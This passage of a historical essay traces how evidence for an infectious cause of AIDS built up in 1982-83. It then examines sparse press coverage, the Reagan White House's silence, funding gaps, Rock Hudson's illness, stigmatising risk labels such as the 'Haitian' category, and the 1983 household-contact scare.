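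If the patients belonged to a small circle, a microbe could explain why the disease was concentrated there, but so could a drug that its members shared. The editors acknowledged this. They wrote that sex with a patient might simply indicate "a certain style of life", and cited a New York study by Michael Marmor and colleagues that associated amyl nitrite with a higher risk of Kaposi's sarcoma.

Auerbach and Darrow then extended the inquiry to 90 patients across the country, about three-quarters of the gay men with reported AIDS who were still alive. They linked 40 of them, in ten cities, through sex with another patient. That made a purely local toxin unlikely, but men in different cities could still have shared habits that caused the disease. Looking back, Curran and Jaffe write that the two studies "strongly suggested" a sexually transmissible agent, and they attribute the later scepticism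 to "competing hypotheses or merely denial". That seems a little harsh for the summer of 1982, when infection was the best single explanation but a careful reader of the CDC's own bulletin still had grounds to doubt it.

### Patients the other theories did not predict

By July 1982 the CDC knew of more than 440 cases, including recent immigrants from Haiti and heterosexual men and women who injected drugs, as its director noted in a letter on the first haemophilia cases (Foege (1982), in *Pneumocystis carinii pneumonia among patients with Hemophilia*). Poppers could not easily explain these patients, but a defender of the drug theory could say that heroin damaged immunity in its own way. The cases in men with haemophilia were much harder to explain with the drug theory.

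On 16 July 1982, the CDC's *Pneumocystis carinii Pneumonia among Persons with Hemophilia A* reported three cases of PCP. The patients were 62, 59 and 27 years old and lived in New York State, Colorado and Ohio. All were heterosexual, and none had a history of injecting drugs. All had severe haemophilia and received frequent injections of factor concentrate, a clotting medicine that manufacturers made from the pooled plasma of a thousand or more donors. The task force searched the pentamidine records again, from 1980 to 1982, and found no earlier request for a patient with haemophilia. Patients had been using concentrate for more than a decade, so something about it had probably changed.

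No two of the men were known to have received concentrate from the same batch. This was evidence against a single contaminated batch and was consistent with an infection that had entered the plasma supply through several donors. It did not rule out immune overload, because concentrate contains a lot of foreign protein and a patient with severe haemophilia might inject it for years. *UK Infected Blood Inquiry*, a historical appraisal, records that the virologist Richard Tedder was still weighing that explanation against an infectious agent in February 1984.

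The overload theory was partly right. According to the same appraisal, some haemophilia patients without the virus also had abnormal immune cells, because of other components of the concentrate. The theory could explain abnormal blood test results in people who were well, but it did much less to explain why patients had suddenly begun to die of PCP.

In December the CDC's *Update on Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS) among Patients with Hemophilia A* added four definite cases and a suspected one. One man had only mild haemophilia and had used concentrate fairly seldom, which did not fit well with the theory that years of heavy exposure were to blame. Two of the five were boys aged ten and seven. Most of the patients were the first people with AIDS in their city, state or region, and investigators found no contact with anyone in the groups already at risk. If they had caught an infection,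 the concentrate was the obvious source.

In the same issue of the bulletin, the CDC's *Possible Transfusion-Associated Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)* described the case of a baby in San Francisco. He was born in March 1981 with a blood disorder and received blood products from 19 donors in his first month. By 20 months he had severe immune deficiency and an opportunistic infection. One of the donors, a 48-year-old man, had seemed healthy when he gave blood on 10 March, and the baby received his platelets the next day. Eight months later the donor began to feel tired. In December he was in hospital with PCP, and he died in August 1982.

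The baby had no sexual history, no drug habit and no long record of infections, and his parents belonged to none of the groups at risk. Coincidence was a weak explanation. Even if all 788 adults then on the CDC's list had lived in San Francisco, a city of about 680,000, the chance that any of 19 randomly chosen residents was among them would have been only about 2 per cent, and many of the 788 lived in New York. The order of events makes the case especially informative, because if the platelets did carry the cause, a person could pass it on while feeling well, months before anybody could diagnose him. The CDC was still cautious, because some babies are born with defective immunity and no test could show that this one had AIDS.

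A week later, the CDC's *Unexplained Immunodeficiency and Opportunistic Infections in Infants* described four more infants, none of them known to have received blood. One infant's mother had injected drugs and died of PCP. Another infant, a girl in San Francisco, had two half-sisters with the same kind of immune deficiency. The three girls had the same mother, who also injected drugs, but they had different fathers and had not lived together. An inherited disorder was possible, but it would have had to follow a pattern of inheritance that nobody had described for this kind of deficiency. Arye Rubinstein, whose young patients in the Bronx had earlier failed to convince visitors from the CDC, was among the doctors who reported cases. The evidence from infants was still the weakest among the new groups, because the health of two infants' parents was unknown and one of those infants had immune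 responses that were unusual for AIDS.

*Immunodeficiency among Female Sexual Partners of Males with Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome*, published by the CDC in January 1983, described two women. The first, aged 37, had PCP. She had lived since 1976 with a man who had injected drugs and who died of AIDS two months before the report. The second, aged 23, had swollen glands and abnormal immune cells, and her only sexual partner since the summer of 1981 was a bisexual man with AIDS. Both women said they had never injected drugs. People sometimes conceal drug use, so two denials prove little. But the CDC also knew of four women with opportunistic infections whose steady partners injected drugs and had no obvious illness, and it suggested that these men might be healthy carriers.

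By late 1982, knowledge of who was at risk was changing quickly. *The Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome* (Quagliarello, 1982), a review that reached its journal on 18 November, still described the people at risk as mainly gay men and drug users. Within the next eight weeks, the CDC reported the cases of the transfused baby, the other infants and the female partners in its bulletin.

Suppose that in June 1982 someone gave the infectious explanation even odds, then judged each of the four new groups three times as likely to appear if that explanation was true as if it was false. After January 1983, the odds would be 3⁴, or 81 to 1. If each group were only twice as likely, they would be 16 to 1. Both figures are too high to take literally because the observations were not independent, since doctors who had read about one unexpected patient were more likely to report the next. Still, a microbe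 in blood and semen could explain all four groups, while each rival theory now needed a separate explanation for each group. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* describes how the biologist Peter Duesberg and his followers nevertheless went on blaming recreational drugs long after researchers had found the virus.

### The resemblance to hepatitis B

Doctors already knew that hepatitis B behaved this way. It spreads through sex, shared needles and blood products, and from mother to child, and some people carry it for years without symptoms. The first report had included a hint, since four of the five Los Angeles men had antibodies from a past hepatitis B infection. As doctors identified more groups at risk of AIDS, those groups came to resemble the ones at risk of hepatitis B.

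The comparison with hepatitis B let people make predictions without knowing the cause. Anybody who took it seriously after the haemophilia cases of July 1982 would have expected cases among recipients of ordinary transfusions and infants of infected mothers before the bulletin reported either. It also suggested that needles could endanger nurses and laboratory workers. In November 1982 the CDC issued precautions for them based on its existing hepatitis B advice, although it had documented no cases of AIDS from such work. The comparison was equally useful in not predicting spread through sharing an office, since people do not catch hepatitis B that way and nothing suggested that they caught AIDS that way.

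The analogy with hepatitis B was imperfect. Needle injuries later infected some health workers with HIV, but far less often than with hepatitis B. A more serious difference was that hepatitis B usually causes symptoms within six months if it causes them at all, and most adults clear the virus. So although the analogy correctly suggested that there would be healthy carriers, it gave no reason to expect that nearly all of them would eventually fall ill.

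### The advice of March 1983

On 21 December 1982, the CDC's director sent out *AIDS PREVENTION WORKGROUP*, an invitation to draft national advice. The CDC, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health jointly issued the advice on 4 March 1983 as *Prevention of Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*. By then the CDC had received reports of more than 1,200 cases and 450 deaths. French researchers did not publish their description of the virus until May.

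The agencies told people to avoid sex with anyone known or suspected to have AIDS, and warned members of high-risk groups that having many partners raised their risk. They asked everyone in those groups not to give blood or plasma for the time being. They listed all Haitian immigrants as a high-risk group, a label that did lasting harm. They also called for research on screening donors, for doctors to give transfusions only when necessary, and for safer blood products for people with haemophilia.

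Curran and Jaffe judge that, in retrospect, the recommendations "appear to have been essentially correct". That is fair on how the disease spread, since the agencies identified sex and blood as routes, thought mother-to-child transmission was possible, and found no sign of spread through casual contact. *Reflections on 30 Years of AIDS* likewise says the essential epidemiology was established within two years of the first report, though the argument over blood continued for months after the CDC thought the evidence was clear.

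The agencies badly underestimated the delay between exposure and recognizable illness. Drawing on the Los Angeles cluster and other findings, they put it at "several months to 2 years", but the true average is about ten years. The first patients were mostly people who had fallen ill quickly, and Auerbach and Darrow had asked only about partners in the five years before symptoms, so they could not have found a delay longer than five years. No one could have known the right figure in 1983, but the agencies could have presented two years as a minimum instead of the upper end of the range.

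The mistake made the epidemic look smaller than it was. Reports had risen from about one a day in 1981 to three or four a day by the turn of 1983, doubling roughly every nine months. With a fixed delay of two years, 2^(*L*/*d*) is 2^(24/9), or about six infected people for each patient. For the 1,200 reported cases, that would have been about 7,500 people. Researchers later used a blood test to estimate that hundreds of thousands of Americans had been infected by then. The agencies did warn that there might be far more carriers than patients, partly because many apparently healthy gay men and haemophilia patients had abnormal immune tests. The warning was right, although in some of the haemophilia patients the concentrate itself had caused the abnormality.

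The most definite advice about sex concerned people known or suspected to have AIDS. This is odd because, according to the same document, the disease could probably spread before anyone could recognize it, and a medical examination would not identify everyone who could pass it on. A man who followed the advice exactly could still have caught the virus from a partner who looked well. The warning about numbers of partners addressed that danger, but only in general terms.

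The agencies also did not advise drug users to stop sharing needles, though they observed that sharing exposed them to blood-borne infections. They gave no advice to women who were pregnant or might become pregnant, and they did not mention condoms. Lack of evidence can't explain the omission about needles, since the agencies had presented the evidence themselves. It better explains the omission of condoms, because no one had yet shown that they worked against AIDS. But when the CDC recommended condoms after the virus was discovered, it added that their efficacy "has not yet been proven". It could have given the same advice, with the same caveat, in March 1983.

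## 1981 to 1985: why the press and the White House paid little attention

Few Americans could have learned much about AIDS from the news by March 1983, when the three agencies issued their advice. From June 1981 to April 1983, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the three big television networks' evening news programmes together carried 59 stories about the disease, fewer than three a month. President Ronald Reagan did not speak about it in public until September 1985, after more than 5,000 Americans had died of it.

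It is fairer to compare press coverage of AIDS with coverage of another new disease of the same period, and to compare newspapers that had the same information, than to measure coverage against the eventual death toll. Editors in 1982 did not know how large the epidemic would become.

### How little coverage there was

In July 1976, members of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, began to fall ill after a convention at a Philadelphia hotel. The illness, which reporters soon called Legionnaires' disease, affected 182 people and killed 29. The *New York Times* published 62 stories about it in August and September, 11 of them on the front page. In the 19 months to the end of 1982, the newspaper published seven stories about AIDS. By then there were 800 reported cases and 350 deaths, according to the sociologist Nelkin (1991) in *AIDS and the News Media*. That is about two stories per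 death from Legionnaires' disease and one per 50 deaths from AIDS.

The comparison with Legionnaires' disease is a little unfair. The Legionnaires fell ill within days of one another after staying in the same city, while the government was preparing for swine flu, which some people at first suspected was the cause. The AIDS deaths were spread over many months and several cities. But the contrast remains when the two diseases are compared at similar numbers of cases. The CDC had recorded 159 cases of AIDS by the end of 1981. Nelkin counted six *Times* stories in 1982, which leaves just one for 1981.

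Some reporters covered the story early. The *San Francisco Chronicle* ran an unsigned article by its science writer, David Perlman, on page four the day after the CDC published its first report, according to RealClearPublicAffairs' *Great American Stories How Reporter Randy Shilts Saved Lives* (2020). On 3 July, the *New York Times* published a piece by its medical reporter, Lawrence Altman, and NPR, the public radio network, broadcast one by Laurie Garrett. After that, most news organisations dropped the subject. Starting in 1981, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* both went six months without a story on it, although many of the patients lived in their cities.

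The table sets Nelkin's counts for two newspapers beside the number of new cases, rounded from the CDC's running totals.

| Year | New US cases | *New York Times* stories | *San Francisco Chronicle* stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 640 | 6 | 16 |
| 1983 | 2,200 | 126 | 155 |
| 1984 | 4,700 | 70 | 189 |
| 1985 | 8,200 | 375 | 414 |
| 1986 | 13,000 | 356 | 440 |

Press coverage is hardest to excuse in 1984, when the *Times* cut its AIDS coverage by 44 per cent even though new cases more than doubled and American scientists announced that they had found the virus. In the collection *AIDS: The Making of a Chronic Disease* (1991), Timothy Cook and David Colby found no AIDS stories on the television networks' evening news in 1981 and six in 1982. Airtime rose in 1983, then fell in 1984 and early 1985. Medical journals published more articles about AIDS in each of those years, so the decline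 did not reflect a loss of interest among doctors.

A larger count by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, covers 1981 to 2002 and peaks at more than 5,000 stories in 1987. It is less useful for the early years because the researchers could not search the *Miami Herald* before 1983 or the *Los Angeles Times* before 1985. Some of the apparent rise in 1985 comes from adding the *Los Angeles Times*. Nelkin followed the same two papers throughout, so her count does not have this problem.

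By the middle of 1983, despite sparse coverage, 92 per cent of Americans told pollsters that they knew of the disease. But respondents showed little concern that it would become a large epidemic, and no national poll included a question about it from late August 1983 to the end of June 1985.

### Was it prejudice?

Many people have blamed the neglect on hostility to gay men, and there is good evidence for this. The *New York Times* would not print the word "gay" outside quotations until several years into the epidemic, and one of its former editors thought stories about gay people were unsuitable for the paper. The *Times* also did not cover a circus performance held in aid of AIDS work in April 1983, although 18,000 people filled Madison Square Garden for it and celebrities including Leonard Bernstein took part.

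The television networks portrayed patients differently depending on how they had caught the disease. Cook and Colby found that the networks filmed people with haemophilia at home with their families, but showed gay men alone, in parks, cafés and doctors' offices. Reporters stressed that haemophilia patients could not avoid the risk. All three networks ran one report each on the outbreak among gay men, then turned to its spread to other people.

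The *Chronicle* covered AIDS more than the *Times* did, although both had the same CDC bulletins and medical journals and New York had several times as many patients as San Francisco. Nelkin attributes the difference to the political influence of San Francisco's gay residents. By 1984 the *Chronicle* was the only newspaper that covered the gay community as a regular beat, and it had a gay reporter, Randy Shilts, working on AIDS full time. *Covering the Plague Years* (Kinsella, 1988) found that coverage elsewhere often depended on individual reporters' initiative and their own connection to the epidemic.

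Reporters who showed that initiative could not always get their articles published. Jerry Bishop, an established science writer at the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote an article about AIDS early in 1982. His editor rejected it, and it appeared in *Discover* magazine instead. Nelkin says the *Times* also declined to publish an article Altman wrote in 1981.

Prejudice against gay men explains the sparse coverage of the first two years better than it explains the decline in 1984. In the Kaiser Family Foundation's sample, every story from 1981 focused on gay men, but only 22 per cent did in 1984. Reporters had many other patients to write about by then, but coverage still fell.

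### Taste, officials and the lack of events

Editors also disliked the subject matter. Reporting how AIDS spread meant discussing semen and anal sex, and television producers worried about families watching the news over dinner. Television was slower than newspapers to cover the disease, as we would expect if taste was a large part of the problem. But the networks did cover it in 1983, so squeamishness probably made reports vague more often than it prevented them. Journalists wrote of "bodily fluids", which left readers wondering whether saliva and sweat could spread AIDS.

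Reporters relied heavily on officials and scientists to tell them what was news. The first *Times* story shows the risk of this. Box Turtle Bulletin (2016), a blog, reprints the passage in which James Curran of the CDC said there was no apparent danger of contagion to people who were not gay. He said the best evidence was that nobody had reported a case in a woman or outside the gay community. This was some evidence against a disease that spreads like flu, but none against one that spreads through sex, which could stay within one group for years. The CDC had also just asked doctors to look for the disease in gay men, so they were more likely to find it there. A reporter could have noticed both problems in July 1981 without knowing anything about a virus.

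Reporters' dependence on officials also helps to explain the coverage in 1984. Scientists and politicians call news conferences to announce progress, not failed experiments or inadequate budgets. When Margaret Heckler, the health secretary, announced the discovery of the virus that April, she predicted that a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. The networks added some caution, but her optimism dominated their reports. Gay organisations were complaining loudly about government inaction, but no reporters were regularly assigned to cover them, and they usually got on the air only by appearing at official events such as congressional hearings. By 1985 the network news had quoted gay spokespeople on screen 15 times and other authorities, such as doctors and politicians, 95 times.

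The epidemic also grew steadily, with cases doubling about every nine months. That is very fast growth, but it gave daily news no single event to report. Coverage rose in the summer of 1983, the second half of 1985 and early 1987, each time after a scare, a celebrity's illness or a political dispute. The lack of a distinct event explains much of the contrast with Legionnaires' disease, but not the contrast between the *Times* and the *Chronicle*, since the epidemic was equally gradual for both.

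### The fear of causing panic

Journalists worried about frightening people, particularly after a medical journal suggested in May 1983 that AIDS might spread through ordinary household contact. The six large news organisations carried 39 stories that month and 62 in June, some of them about the fear itself. An ABC report of 20 June called it "a delicate balancing act" to raise concern about the disease while reducing panic.

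Reporters usually kept that balance by quoting both sides, which worked badly on television. Cook and Colby describe a CBS report on prisons in which an official explained how AIDS was known to spread, and the reporter said it was probably not spreading fast among inmates. The report also showed a guard shouting that people would die unless someone got the infected prisoners out. The guard was wrong about the danger but much more memorable than the official.

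The *Times* went from 29 stories in July to six in September. Cook and Colby suspect that news organisations turned to other subjects because each story about fear seemed to create more of it. Their guess fits the timing, but they inferred it from the broadcasts, not from anything editors told them. Worry about panic cannot explain the silence of 1981 and 1982, because there was no panic then.

*Looking back at early AIDS coverage* (National Association of Science Writers, 2014) quotes an interview in which Altman recalled early complaints that AIDS was getting coverage at the expense of other diseases. The complaint had some merit. Heart disease and cancer each killed several hundred thousand Americans in 1982, so an editor who gave space in proportion to current deaths would have given AIDS almost none. The case for more coverage rested on how quickly the disease was growing and, as Altman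 said, on the fact that people can do something to avoid catching a communicable disease. He had been harsher in 2001, when he wrote that doctors, journalists, governments and the public looked "shockingly slow", though he added that he was writing with hindsight.

### Could good journalism have caused the neglect?

Drawing these explanations together, Cook argued that AIDS stayed out of the news mainly because reporters followed the normal rules of their profession, not because they were bigoted or lazy. Journalists are taught to rely on authoritative sources, to choose subjects that affect most of their audience, to avoid spreading alarm, to report both sides and to move on when a story is no longer new. Each rule is sensible, but a reporter who followed them all would wait for an official to announce something, report it in a reassuring way and then drop it. Journalists were already being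 careful, so telling them to be more careful would not have helped.

This argument is convincing for the period from mid-1983 to mid-1985, but less so for the first two years, when Bishop and Altman wrote articles that their papers did not run and the *Chronicle*, working under much the same professional rules, printed more. Cook could reply that the rule about choosing subjects for a general audience was itself the problem, since editors imagined that audience as middle-class families and assumed that it did not include gay men. On that reading, much of the effect of prejudice came through an ordinary news judgement that an editor could make without feeling any hostility.

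Cook credits Shilts and Charles Ortleb, the publisher of the *New York Native*, with early and thorough coverage, but admits that both made big mistakes. *Newsweek*, the first news magazine to put AIDS on its cover, later printed an alarmist extract from a book by two sexologists. Cook thought such errors might be unavoidable when journalists report aggressively on something nobody yet understands.

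### Jokes in the White House briefing room

The White House took its first question about AIDS on 15 October 1982. The reporter Lester Kinsolving asked Larry Speakes, the president's spokesman, whether Reagan had any reaction to an epidemic of more than 600 cases, a third of them fatal. When Kinsolving mentioned that people called it the "gay plague", other reporters laughed. Speakes said, "I don't have it," and asked whether Kinsolving did. When Kinsolving asked whether anybody in the White House knew about the epidemic, Speakes said he didn't think so.

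Kinsolving kept asking. In June 1983 Speakes said that the president had been briefed on AIDS some months before, and joked that Kinsolving was gay. In December 1984, when the CDC had counted more than 7,000 cases, Speakes said he had not heard the president express any concern about the disease, and people in the room laughed again.

These exchanges became notorious after a short documentary, *When AIDS Was Funny*, used the recordings in 2015. They are good evidence that the president's spokesman did not take the disease seriously and felt no pressure to, but weaker evidence about Reagan, because Speakes said he had never asked for the president's opinion. They also reflect badly on the press corps, which was waiting for the president to make news about AIDS instead of asking him about it. Reagan held about 30 news conferences between the first AIDS report and September 1985 before any reporter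 asked him about the disease. In the 1984 election campaign, neither he nor his opponent, Walter Mondale, made a public statement on AIDS, and no reporter raised it with them.

Health Secretary Margaret Heckler told a meeting of mayors in June 1983 that AIDS was her department's number one health priority. That month White House officials met representatives of the National Gay Task Force. In August they met conservative activists, one of whom wanted Reagan to condemn homosexuality and link it to the disease. No record exists of an internal White House discussion of AIDS for the next two years. Heckler said in 2006 that she never had a chance to talk to Reagan about the epidemic because it was never on the agenda at cabinet meetings.

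Reagan first discussed AIDS in public on 17 September 1985, answering a question at a news conference. He called it a "top priority". Asked whether he would send his own children to school with a child who had AIDS, he sympathised with worried parents and said that the medical profession had not said unequivocally that it was safe. Less than three weeks earlier, the CDC had advised that most infected children should be allowed in class. In February 1986 Reagan asked Surgeon General C. Everett Koop for a major report on the disease. He gave his first major speech on the subject to doctors in Philadelphia on 1 April 1987. He gave his first speech devoted entirely to AIDS at the end of May, almost six years after the CDC's first report.

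Reagan's critics attribute his silence to homophobia or to a desire for conservative Christian votes. His defenders reply that he had gay friends and that his public opposition in 1978 helped defeat a ballot measure to ban gay teachers from California's schools. Some attribute his silence to ignorance. John Hutton, one of his doctors, recalled that until the summer of 1985 Reagan thought AIDS was like measles and would go away. Ignorance may clear him of malice, but it is a poor defence for a president, because his own health department had been publishing the case counts for four years.

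### What the agencies wanted and what they got

Federal health agencies normally request money through the health department rather than asking Congress directly. The department sends its own proposals to the White House budget office, which settles what the president will request. Officials are then expected to defend that request in public, even if they had privately asked for something different.

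On 12 April 1983 Don Francis, a CDC epidemiologist working on AIDS, wrote to the agency's assistant director that inadequate funding had "seriously restricted our work". On the same day Heckler told Congress that AIDS research needed no additional money. The agencies were paying for that research out of their general budgets, which the administration was trying to cut along with most other nonmilitary spending. Five weeks later Congress voted $2.6 million, the first money set aside specifically for AIDS, and Reagan signed the bill. Henry Waxman, the California congressman who pressed hardest for the money, said it was approved only because its supporters had hidden it in an emergency fund alongside money for Legionnaires' disease and toxic shock syndrome. Congress had also been slow to act, letting an earlier AIDS funding bill die in committee in the autumn of 1982.

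Critics often cite a government comparison of research spending in the 1982 fiscal year, which was about $36,100 per death for toxic shock, $34,800 for Legionnaires' disease and $9,000 for AIDS. But spending per death is a crude measure, because much of the cost of investigating a new disease is the same whether it kills 50 people or 500, so the figure falls as deaths rise. It is more telling that scientists already understood toxic shock well by then, while nobody knew what caused AIDS.

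The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, prepared its *Review of the Public Health Service's Response to AIDS* (1985) for two House subcommittees. It credited the Public Health Service, which includes the CDC and the National Institutes of Health, with laying most of the foundation for dealing with the epidemic. But it said that support had not always clearly matched what researchers and the agencies themselves thought necessary.

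The budget for fiscal 1986 shows the gap most clearly. According to The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer research, the administration amended its request for the CDC's AIDS work, raising it by $26.9 million to $45.6 million. The original request must therefore have been $18.7 million, less than the roughly $22.8 million the CDC was already spending in 1985. The amendment brought the AIDS request for the whole Public Health Service to $126.3 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Officials Ask $70 Million More for AIDS* reported that in September 1985 the government's senior health officials told a Senate subcommittee they needed another $70 million, although the budget office had not yet approved the proposal. That would have brought the total to about $196 million. The service ended up with about $234 million, nearly twice what the president had requested.

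Reagan's defenders reasonably point to the growth in spending. The Public Health Service spent about $5.6 million on AIDS in fiscal 1982, $29 million in 1983, $61 million in 1984 and $109 million in 1985. From 1982 to 1986 its spending rose about 42-fold, while the number of new cases a year rose about 20-fold. Reagan did not veto the increases. But Congress provided much of the money over the administration's objections, and in February 1986, on the day Reagan asked Koop for a report, his budget proposed cutting AIDS funding by $51 million for the following year. Keeping pace with cases was also not enough, because each year's cases reflected infections from several years before. The uncertainty of the funding did further harm, because scientists who do not know next year's budget cannot easily start a five-year study.

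### Rock Hudson

Rock Hudson had been one of Hollywood's leading romantic actors and kept his homosexuality secret from the public. In June 1984, a few weeks after attending a state dinner at the White House, he learned that he had AIDS. On 21 July 1985 he collapsed in Paris, where he had gone for an experimental treatment, and four days later his publicist confirmed the diagnosis. Reagan, who knew him slightly, called to wish him well, then asked Hutton to explain the disease. Hudson died on 2 October.

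The *New York Times* published four stories about AIDS in June 1985, 16 in July, 46 in August and 72 in September, by Nelkin's count. The three newspapers and three networks together averaged 14 stories a month before July 1985 and 143 a month from then until the end of 1988. Most of the new stories were not about Hudson. Editors now assigned political and legal reporters to AIDS as well as medical reporters, and those reporters found sources who disagreed with the officials.

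Hudson's illness let editors and viewers picture someone they knew with AIDS, though it added no new information about the size of the epidemic. He was one of nearly 11,000 patients on a list that had been growing at much the same pace for months. He was not the only cause of the change. In August a school in Kokomo, Indiana, kept out Ryan White, a 13-year-old with haemophilia and AIDS, and over the next few months the six news organisations carried 117 stories about him, against 74 about Hudson. How much White contributed is uncertain, because the Kaiser Family Foundation, using a different mix of outlets and its own rules for classifying stories, found that he never accounted for more than 3 per cent of a year's coverage.

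Hudson's effect on the budget is also hard to isolate. Congress doubled the money for finding a cure within weeks of his death, but the health officials had asked for their extra $70 million before he died, and a blood test in use since March was revealing how many people carried the virus. The networks' interest declined again after October, though they never again ignored the disease as they had in June.

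## 1982 to 1985: risk labels, stigma and warnings from within the affected communities

Until researchers found the cause of AIDS, doctors, officials and reporters could describe it only by who had it. By mid-September 1982 the CDC had received reports of 593 cases, about three-quarters of them in gay or bisexual men. For a gay man in New York, a list of the groups at risk was the most practical warning available. But landlords and employers could use the same list to decide whom to avoid, and people outside those groups could take it to mean that they were safe.

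In 1982 they were nearly right. Only about 30 of the 593 patients fell outside the listed groups, about one case for every eight million Americans. But the list was based on people who had already fallen ill, so it was a poor guide to where the infection was spreading.

### From GRID to AIDS

For more than a year the disease had no settled name. The CDC called it "Kaposi's sarcoma and opportunistic infections in previously healthy persons", which didn't single out any group but was too long for a headline. Some doctors preferred "gay-related immune deficiency", or GRID, a phrase the *New York Times* first printed on 11 May 1982, according to SPARC's *1982/83 AIDS CRISIS*. That name was already misleading, because five of the eleven men in Masur's study, published the previous December, used drugs and were not known to be gay.

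On 24 September the CDC adopted "acquired immune deficiency syndrome" in its bulletin. The new name didn't mention any group of patients, but the article that introduced it, the CDC's *Update on Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, sorted the patients into groups. According to *Addressing Future Epidemics*, four of these became known as the "4H club": homosexuals, haemophiliacs, heroin users and Haitians. Heroin users could be infected by sharing needles, and haemophiliacs by injecting clotting factor concentrate. Being gay was only a rough stand-in for a route of infection, and being Haitian didn't indicate one at all.

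The CDC put each patient in only one group, so a gay man who injected drugs counted as gay. About 12 per cent of the gay and bisexual patients, some 53 men, had injected drugs, and another 77 or so patients were in the drug group. Roughly 130 patients, or 22 per cent, had therefore injected drugs, but the summary gave the drug users' share as 13 per cent. Nobody could tell how the 53 men had caught the disease, and sex was a reasonable guess, but the lower figure made needles look less important than they were.

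AIDS was even harder to recognize in women. By late June 1983 they made up 109 of 1,641 reported cases, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *AIDS Alarm*, a public television broadcast. None of the four labels described a woman whose partner injected drugs, so a doctor who had learned the list had little reason to suspect AIDS in her. The case definition made this worse. In September 1982 the CDC left out tuberculosis, thrush and shingles because people with normal immunity get them too, although tuberculosis was common among drug users with the virus. The agency added tuberculosis of the lungs, repeated bacterial pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer only in 1993. Excluding common illnesses made sense when there was no test for the virus, but it is harder to defend after 1985.

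CDC staff did see part of the problem. The agency had first told doctors to watch for the disease in gay men, but in the September update it asked them to report cases whether or not the patient belonged to a listed group, to avoid "a reporting bias". The list was also scientifically useful because it made exceptions stand out. In December 1982, 42 of the 788 adult patients reported to the CDC belonged to no known risk group, and two of those 42 had received blood products in the two years before they fell ill.

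The labels also reduced trust in doctors among the people they most needed to reach. In National Geographic's *Fauci recalls the terrifying early days of the AIDS epidemic*, a man named Ford recalls that talk of a "gay disease" made no sense to him, and says the label kept many gay people from trusting mainstream medicine. His objection was sound, since no known infection depends on whom its host is attracted to. A man who rejected the label for that reason might also have rejected the warning that came with it.

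### The Haitian patients

The CDC followed cases among Haitians for months before publishing anything about them. On 8 February 1982 a task force member circulated a memorandum about young patients whom a dermatologist in Haiti had reported, headed "The Haitian Connection - IV" (Haverkos, 1982, in *KAPOSI'S SARCOMA*). On 9 July the CDC's *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report* (1982) described 34 Haitian patients in five states: 21 in Florida, ten in Brooklyn and one each in California, Georgia and New Jersey. Thirty were men, and nearly half of the 34 had died. Seven of the Miami patients had toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in the brain. Doctors had not considered this diagnosis in the first four while those patients were alive.

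Investigators asked 23 men whether they had had sex with men, and none said they had. Only one of 26 patients reported injecting drugs. These answers deserved some caution, because many of the patients had arrived recently, and a migrant who feared deportation had good reason not to tell an official about gay sex or drug use. The bulletin called it "not clear" whether the outbreak was related to the one among gay men and drug users, although the illnesses looked much alike. It drew no conclusion about Haitians in general.

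Haitians did have a disproportionate number of reported cases. They made up 6.1 per cent of the 593 patients in September, or about 36 people. If half a million Haitians were then living in the United States, which is probably a high estimate, their reported rate was about 72 per million, 28 times the national rate of 2.6 per million. But even at that rate, only about one in 13,900 Haitians had been reported with AIDS, so an employer who learned that an applicant was Haitian learned almost nothing about that person's health.

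In March 1983 the three federal agencies nevertheless named Haitian immigrants as a high-risk group in their national advice. Paul Farmer, an American doctor and anthropologist who worked in Haiti, later documented the results in *AIDS and Accusation*. Haitians in the United States lost jobs and homes, and tourists stopped visiting Haiti. David Sencer, the former CDC director who had pressed for swine flu vaccination, was by then running New York City's health department, which stopped listing Haitians as a separate group in 1983. The CDC did the same in April 1985.

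The ban on giving blood began with the same advice, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went on excluding many Haitian donors after the CDC had dropped the category. In February 1990 the FDA widened the rule to cover everybody from Haiti and sub-Saharan Africa. *Could Provider Bias Play a Role in Gynecological Health* notes that people of Haitian origin could not donate even if they did not have the virus. Tens of thousands marched across the Brooklyn Bridge in protest that April, and the FDA abandoned the rule in December.

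The ban was easiest to justify at the start. In 1983 there was no test, blood banks lost few donations by turning away Haitian donors, and even a modest chance of preventing infections would have been enough to justify acting. By 1990, when the FDA made the rule broadest, blood banks had been testing every donation for five years. Tests still missed people infected in the previous few weeks, so excluding a group with more infections had some benefit, but much less than in 1983, and the ban was just as insulting.

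In 2011, Curran and Jaffe defended the reporting of "Haitian entrants" as accurate and, in their view, necessary for public health. They admit that the stigma added to the burdens of thousands of people fleeing poverty and persecution, and they write that most of the cases turned out to be due to heterosexual transmission. Their defence is convincing for the July 1982 report. If the CDC had kept the 34 cases quiet, doctors in Miami and Brooklyn would have gone on missing infections they could treat, and investigators would have lost an early clue that the disease spread between men and women. The defence is much less convincing for the advice of March 1983. Gay men could have fewer partners and drug users could stop sharing needles, but Haitians who read that they were at high risk learned nothing about what to do, except not to give blood.

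### The household-contact scare of May 1983

In *Immune deficiency syndrome in children*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on 6 May 1983, Oleske, Minnefor and colleagues (1983) described eight children from the Newark area who had an unexplained immune deficiency. Four had died, and all eight came from families with a recognised risk of AIDS. The researchers concluded that children in "high-risk households" could get AIDS and that sex, drug use or exposure to blood products "is not necessary for disease transmission". This was literally correct, since the children had probably caught the virus from their mothers before or during birth, but the word "households" suggested that living with a patient might be enough to catch it.

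Anthony Fauci of the National Institutes of Health wrote the accompanying editorial. He said that if routine close contact could transmit AIDS, the disease took on "an entirely new dimension", and he warned that the long incubation period might be hiding the full effect. The American Medical Association then issued a press release headlined "Evidence suggests household contact may transmit AIDS", which Econlib's *Great Moments in Epidemiology* reproduces. The headline presented Fauci's hypothetical as something evidence supported, though the release did quote his conditional sentence. The Associated Press reported the story, and even the *New York Times* carried the agency's version.

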